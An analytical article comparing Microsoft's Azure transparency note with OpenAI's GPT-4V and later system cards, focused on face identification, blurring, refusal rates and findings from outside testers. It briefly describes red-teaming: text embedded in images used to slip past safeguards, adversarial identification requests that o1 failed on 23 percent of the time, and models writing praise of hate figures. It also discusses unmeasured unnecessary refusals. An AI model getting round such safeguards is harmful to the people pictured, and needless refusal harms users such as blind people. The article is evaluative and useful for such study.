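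OpenAI measured the style of the refusals, counting only concise ones as correct. After the extra training, the model met that standard 72.2 percent of the time for illicit advice, up from 44.4 percent, and 50 percent of the time for ungrounded inferences, up from 7.5 percent.

### The Be My Eyes trial

Much of the burden falls on blind people when a model won't discuss faces. In March 2023, OpenAI began working with Be My Eyes, which makes tools for people who are blind or have low vision, on an assistant that describes photos from a user's phone. Nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tested it until early August. By September the group had grown to 16,000 people, who requested an average of 25,000 descriptions a day.

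The testers found that the model could give wrong answers that sounded confident. One such answer mentioned an item that wasn't on the menu. Errors became rarer and less severe during the trial, but Be My Eyes still warned users not to rely on the assistant to read prescriptions, check ingredients for allergens or cross the street. Users could also switch to a human volunteer, who could check the model's answer.

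Testers repeatedly asked for descriptions of faces, including their own and those of people they met or saw in social media posts. A week before the card came out, Be My Eyes told its users that OpenAI's software might blur faces or leave out facial descriptions, and that the assistant might refuse some photos. Like Microsoft, OpenAI therefore seems to have tried blurring faces, at least during the trial, though its card doesn't list blurring among the safeguards.

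In the card, OpenAI instead planned to let the assistant describe people's faces and features without naming them. Be My Eyes was asking for this too, since it distinguished basic description from identification and accepted that identification raised difficult legal questions. OpenAI hoped to eventually let blind users identify people as sighted people do, if it could address concerns about privacy and bias.

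The plan works only if the model receives images in which faces are visible. A company building a similar assistant on Azure therefore couldn't offer facial descriptions while Microsoft was blurring faces, as De Angeli found in 2025.

### What the outside experts found

Some of the card's most useful findings are qualitative. Medically trained testers found that GPT-4V could interpret the same medical image correctly on one attempt and wrongly on another. It could also confuse left and right. By convention, the right side of a scan shows the left side of the patient, so a model that gets this wrong could place a tumour in the wrong lung. OpenAI concluded that this version was unfit for any medical function. Microsoft's note is less strict, advising customers to avoid diagnosing patients but adding that human review can reduce the risk.

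Testers also found stereotypes in early versions, especially when they asked the model to choose between options and explain its choice. When asked for advice for a woman in a picture, an early version focused on body weight and body positivity. OpenAI made the model refuse such requests about people, which it called a conservative approach. Refusing doesn't necessarily remove the bias, which could still affect the model's other answers.

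The model handled hate symbols inconsistently. It gave the historical meaning of the Templar Cross but missed its modern use by American hate groups. It usually refused when a user named a well-known hate group, but it did not always refuse when the names or symbols were less familiar. It also sometimes wrote songs or poems praising hate figures when a user supplied a picture without naming them. OpenAI added refusals for some of these cases. Microsoft's note mentions hate symbols only as something an image generator might produce, so a customer using the model to moderate users' photos would learn more from OpenAI's system card.

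Other failures matter for routine business tasks. GPT-4V sometimes merged nearby pieces of text in an image, and it could miss characters or mathematical symbols. The order of images could also affect its answer. When testers gave it two state flags and asked which state to move to, it favoured whichever flag came first. Order could also matter for one of Microsoft's sample prompts for the preview, which had the model compare a product photo with a reference image. A customer using that prompt would do well to try the images in both orders.

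OpenAI also tested whether harmful requests written inside images could get past its safeguards, and added software to read and check such text.

### The two documents side by side

The table compares the GPT-4V card with the April 2025 and April 2026 copies of the text tab of Microsoft's note.

| | Microsoft's note | OpenAI's GPT-4V card |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Customers building applications on Azure | Anyone judging how OpenAI prepared the model for release |
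| Evidence | Illustrative examples of harm | Early use, expert testing and internal tests |
| Numbers | No error or refusal rates | Refusal rates, but no rate for harmless requests refused |
| Safeguards | Microsoft's filters and abuse monitoring, plus advice for customers | Trained refusals, plus checks on text and uploaded images |
| Upkeep | Microsoft overwrites the page | OpenAI leaves the dated card in place and writes new cards for later models |

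In Microsoft's defence, the note is guidance for customers, and Microsoft never presented it as a test report. Microsoft also gives customers a separate method for measuring harms in their own systems, which is a good reason not to expect full test results in the note. An insurer assessing photos of damaged cars and a shop tagging clothes could get very different error rates from the same model, so one published figure might mislead them both. The card has the opposite weakness, because developers who read it learn a lot about how GPT-4V fails but little about how to build an application that handles those failures.

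Still, Microsoft wants readers to understand the technology's limitations, and customers can plan for a limitation more easily when they know roughly how often it occurs. Microsoft could have included a few figures with a warning that results vary.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) also includes findings from Microsoft's AI Red Team, which tested GPT-5's reasoning model with more than 70 experts and automated tools that produced almost a million adversarial conversations. The team judged the model at least as safe as o3 in most critical areas, but found that its responses to some people in mental or emotional distress could be improved. Microsoft's note warns of psychological risks from GPT-5 but doesn't report these tests, so Azure customers have to follow a link to OpenAI's card to learn what Microsoft's team found.

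The defence is weakest for face blurring, because the blurring software is Microsoft's and OpenAI's card can't show how often it misses a face. A customer who relies on the blurring to protect people's privacy would need that figure, even in a document meant only as guidance.

### Refusing and blurring

OpenAI's safeguard works only if the model recognises that a user is trying to identify someone, while Microsoft's blurring works whatever the user asks. Azure customers get both safeguards when Microsoft blurs a picture and passes it to a model that OpenAI has trained to refuse such requests.

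Refusals can help when blurring doesn't hide the clue to a person's identity. For example, the model can decline to name an athlete whose numbered jersey is in plain view. But OpenAI measured its 98 percent refusal rate on photos of faces, so the figure doesn't show how often the model declines when the clue is a jersey. The model probably didn't always decline in such cases, given what Microsoft told customers about contextual cues at launch.

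Refusals are also more selective than blurring. A model can describe a smile without naming the person, whereas blurring the face removes the information needed for both. If Azure's software fails to detect a face, the model's training to refuse still provides a second safeguard.

OpenAI published no figure in 2023 for attempts to get around these refusals, but its system card for o3 and o4-mini gives some (OpenAI, 2025). On ordinary requests to identify people, both models and the older o1 scored the maximum of 1. On adversarial requests, o3 scored 0.95, o4-mini 0.88 and o1 0.77. If these scores are the share of requests that the model handled safely, o1 failed on 23% of the adversarial requests. Blurring faces would probably have prevented many of those failures.

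### Do OpenAI's figures hold on Azure?

OpenAI's 2023 figures may not apply to GPT-4 Turbo with Vision on Azure. They describe GPT-4V, an earlier model, and OpenAI's safeguards included its own software around that model, whereas Azure uses Microsoft's filters. The model on Azure also received different pictures. When a face was blurred, the model might have refused less often, because the picture no longer seemed to show anyone it could identify, or it might have behaved much the same.

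Models' abilities also change. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4V could generally locate a photo no more precisely than the city. o3 has since located photos of private homes far more precisely, so customers can't safely assume that the models on Azure still have this limit. They can borrow OpenAI's test categories, but they need to measure the percentages on the model and service they use.

### What the later system cards cover

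For newer models, the April 2026 copy of the note refers readers to OpenAI's system cards for details of capabilities, intended uses or limitations. These are the cards for GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini, o3 and o4-mini, deep research and GPT-5. The text tab doesn't mention the GPT-4V card, and for GPT-4 it recommends OpenAI's research paper instead.

These links give customers a more stable record than the note itself. OpenAI also edits its newer cards, but it marks at least some of the changes. It labelled a section of the GPT-5 card as an addition from April 2026, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a dated change log. OpenAI still publishes separate cards for new models, most recently the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November.

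Customers who follow the links will find less and less about identifying people in photos. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes outside testers' attempts to get the model to identify people, but OpenAI published no new refusal rate for images. It reported finding no risks from text and images beyond those in the GPT-4 and GPT-4V cards.

The GPT-4o card shows how OpenAI could have measured unnecessary refusals. OpenAI trained GPT-4o not to identify people by voice but still to say who first spoke a famous line, such as the opening of the Gettysburg Address. In tests, the model behaved correctly in 98 percent of cases where it should refuse and 83 percent of cases where it should answer. Only the second figure measures unnecessary refusals, and the GPT-4V card has no equivalent for photos.

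The April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini includes the identification scores described above. It also includes a measure of unnecessary refusals, on which o3 scored 0.84, but that measure covers harmless requests on sensitive topics and isn't specific to pictures of people.

Three months later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) introduced a new set of image tests, which cover hate, extremism, illicit activity, attack planning, self-harm and erotic content, but not identifying people. OpenAI used the same set for GPT-5 in August 2025 and for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The ChatGPT agent card also reports a 98.5 percent score for refusing tasks that invade someone's privacy, but it doesn't specify whether any of those tasks involved photos.

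OpenAI doesn't explain the omission. It may have dropped the identification test because models had reached a perfect score on ordinary requests, the reason it gave for planning to stop publishing another set of safety tests. But that wouldn't justify dropping the adversarial version, which even o3 still sometimes failed.

With GPT-5, OpenAI also changed its training method, moving from teaching models either to comply or to refuse towards what it calls safe completions, where the model gives as much help as it safely can. For a portrait, this could mean describing the person's expression and clothes but leaving out the name, much as the Be My Eyes testers had wanted. A refusal rate would measure that behaviour poorly, because a good answer would no longer be a refusal. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI compared how safely the model handled harmful requests with how helpful it was on legitimate ones,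 and found improvement on both. It didn't report separate results for photos of people.

An Azure customer using GPT-5 who follows Microsoft's link to OpenAI's card will therefore find no figure for how often the model identifies people in pictures.
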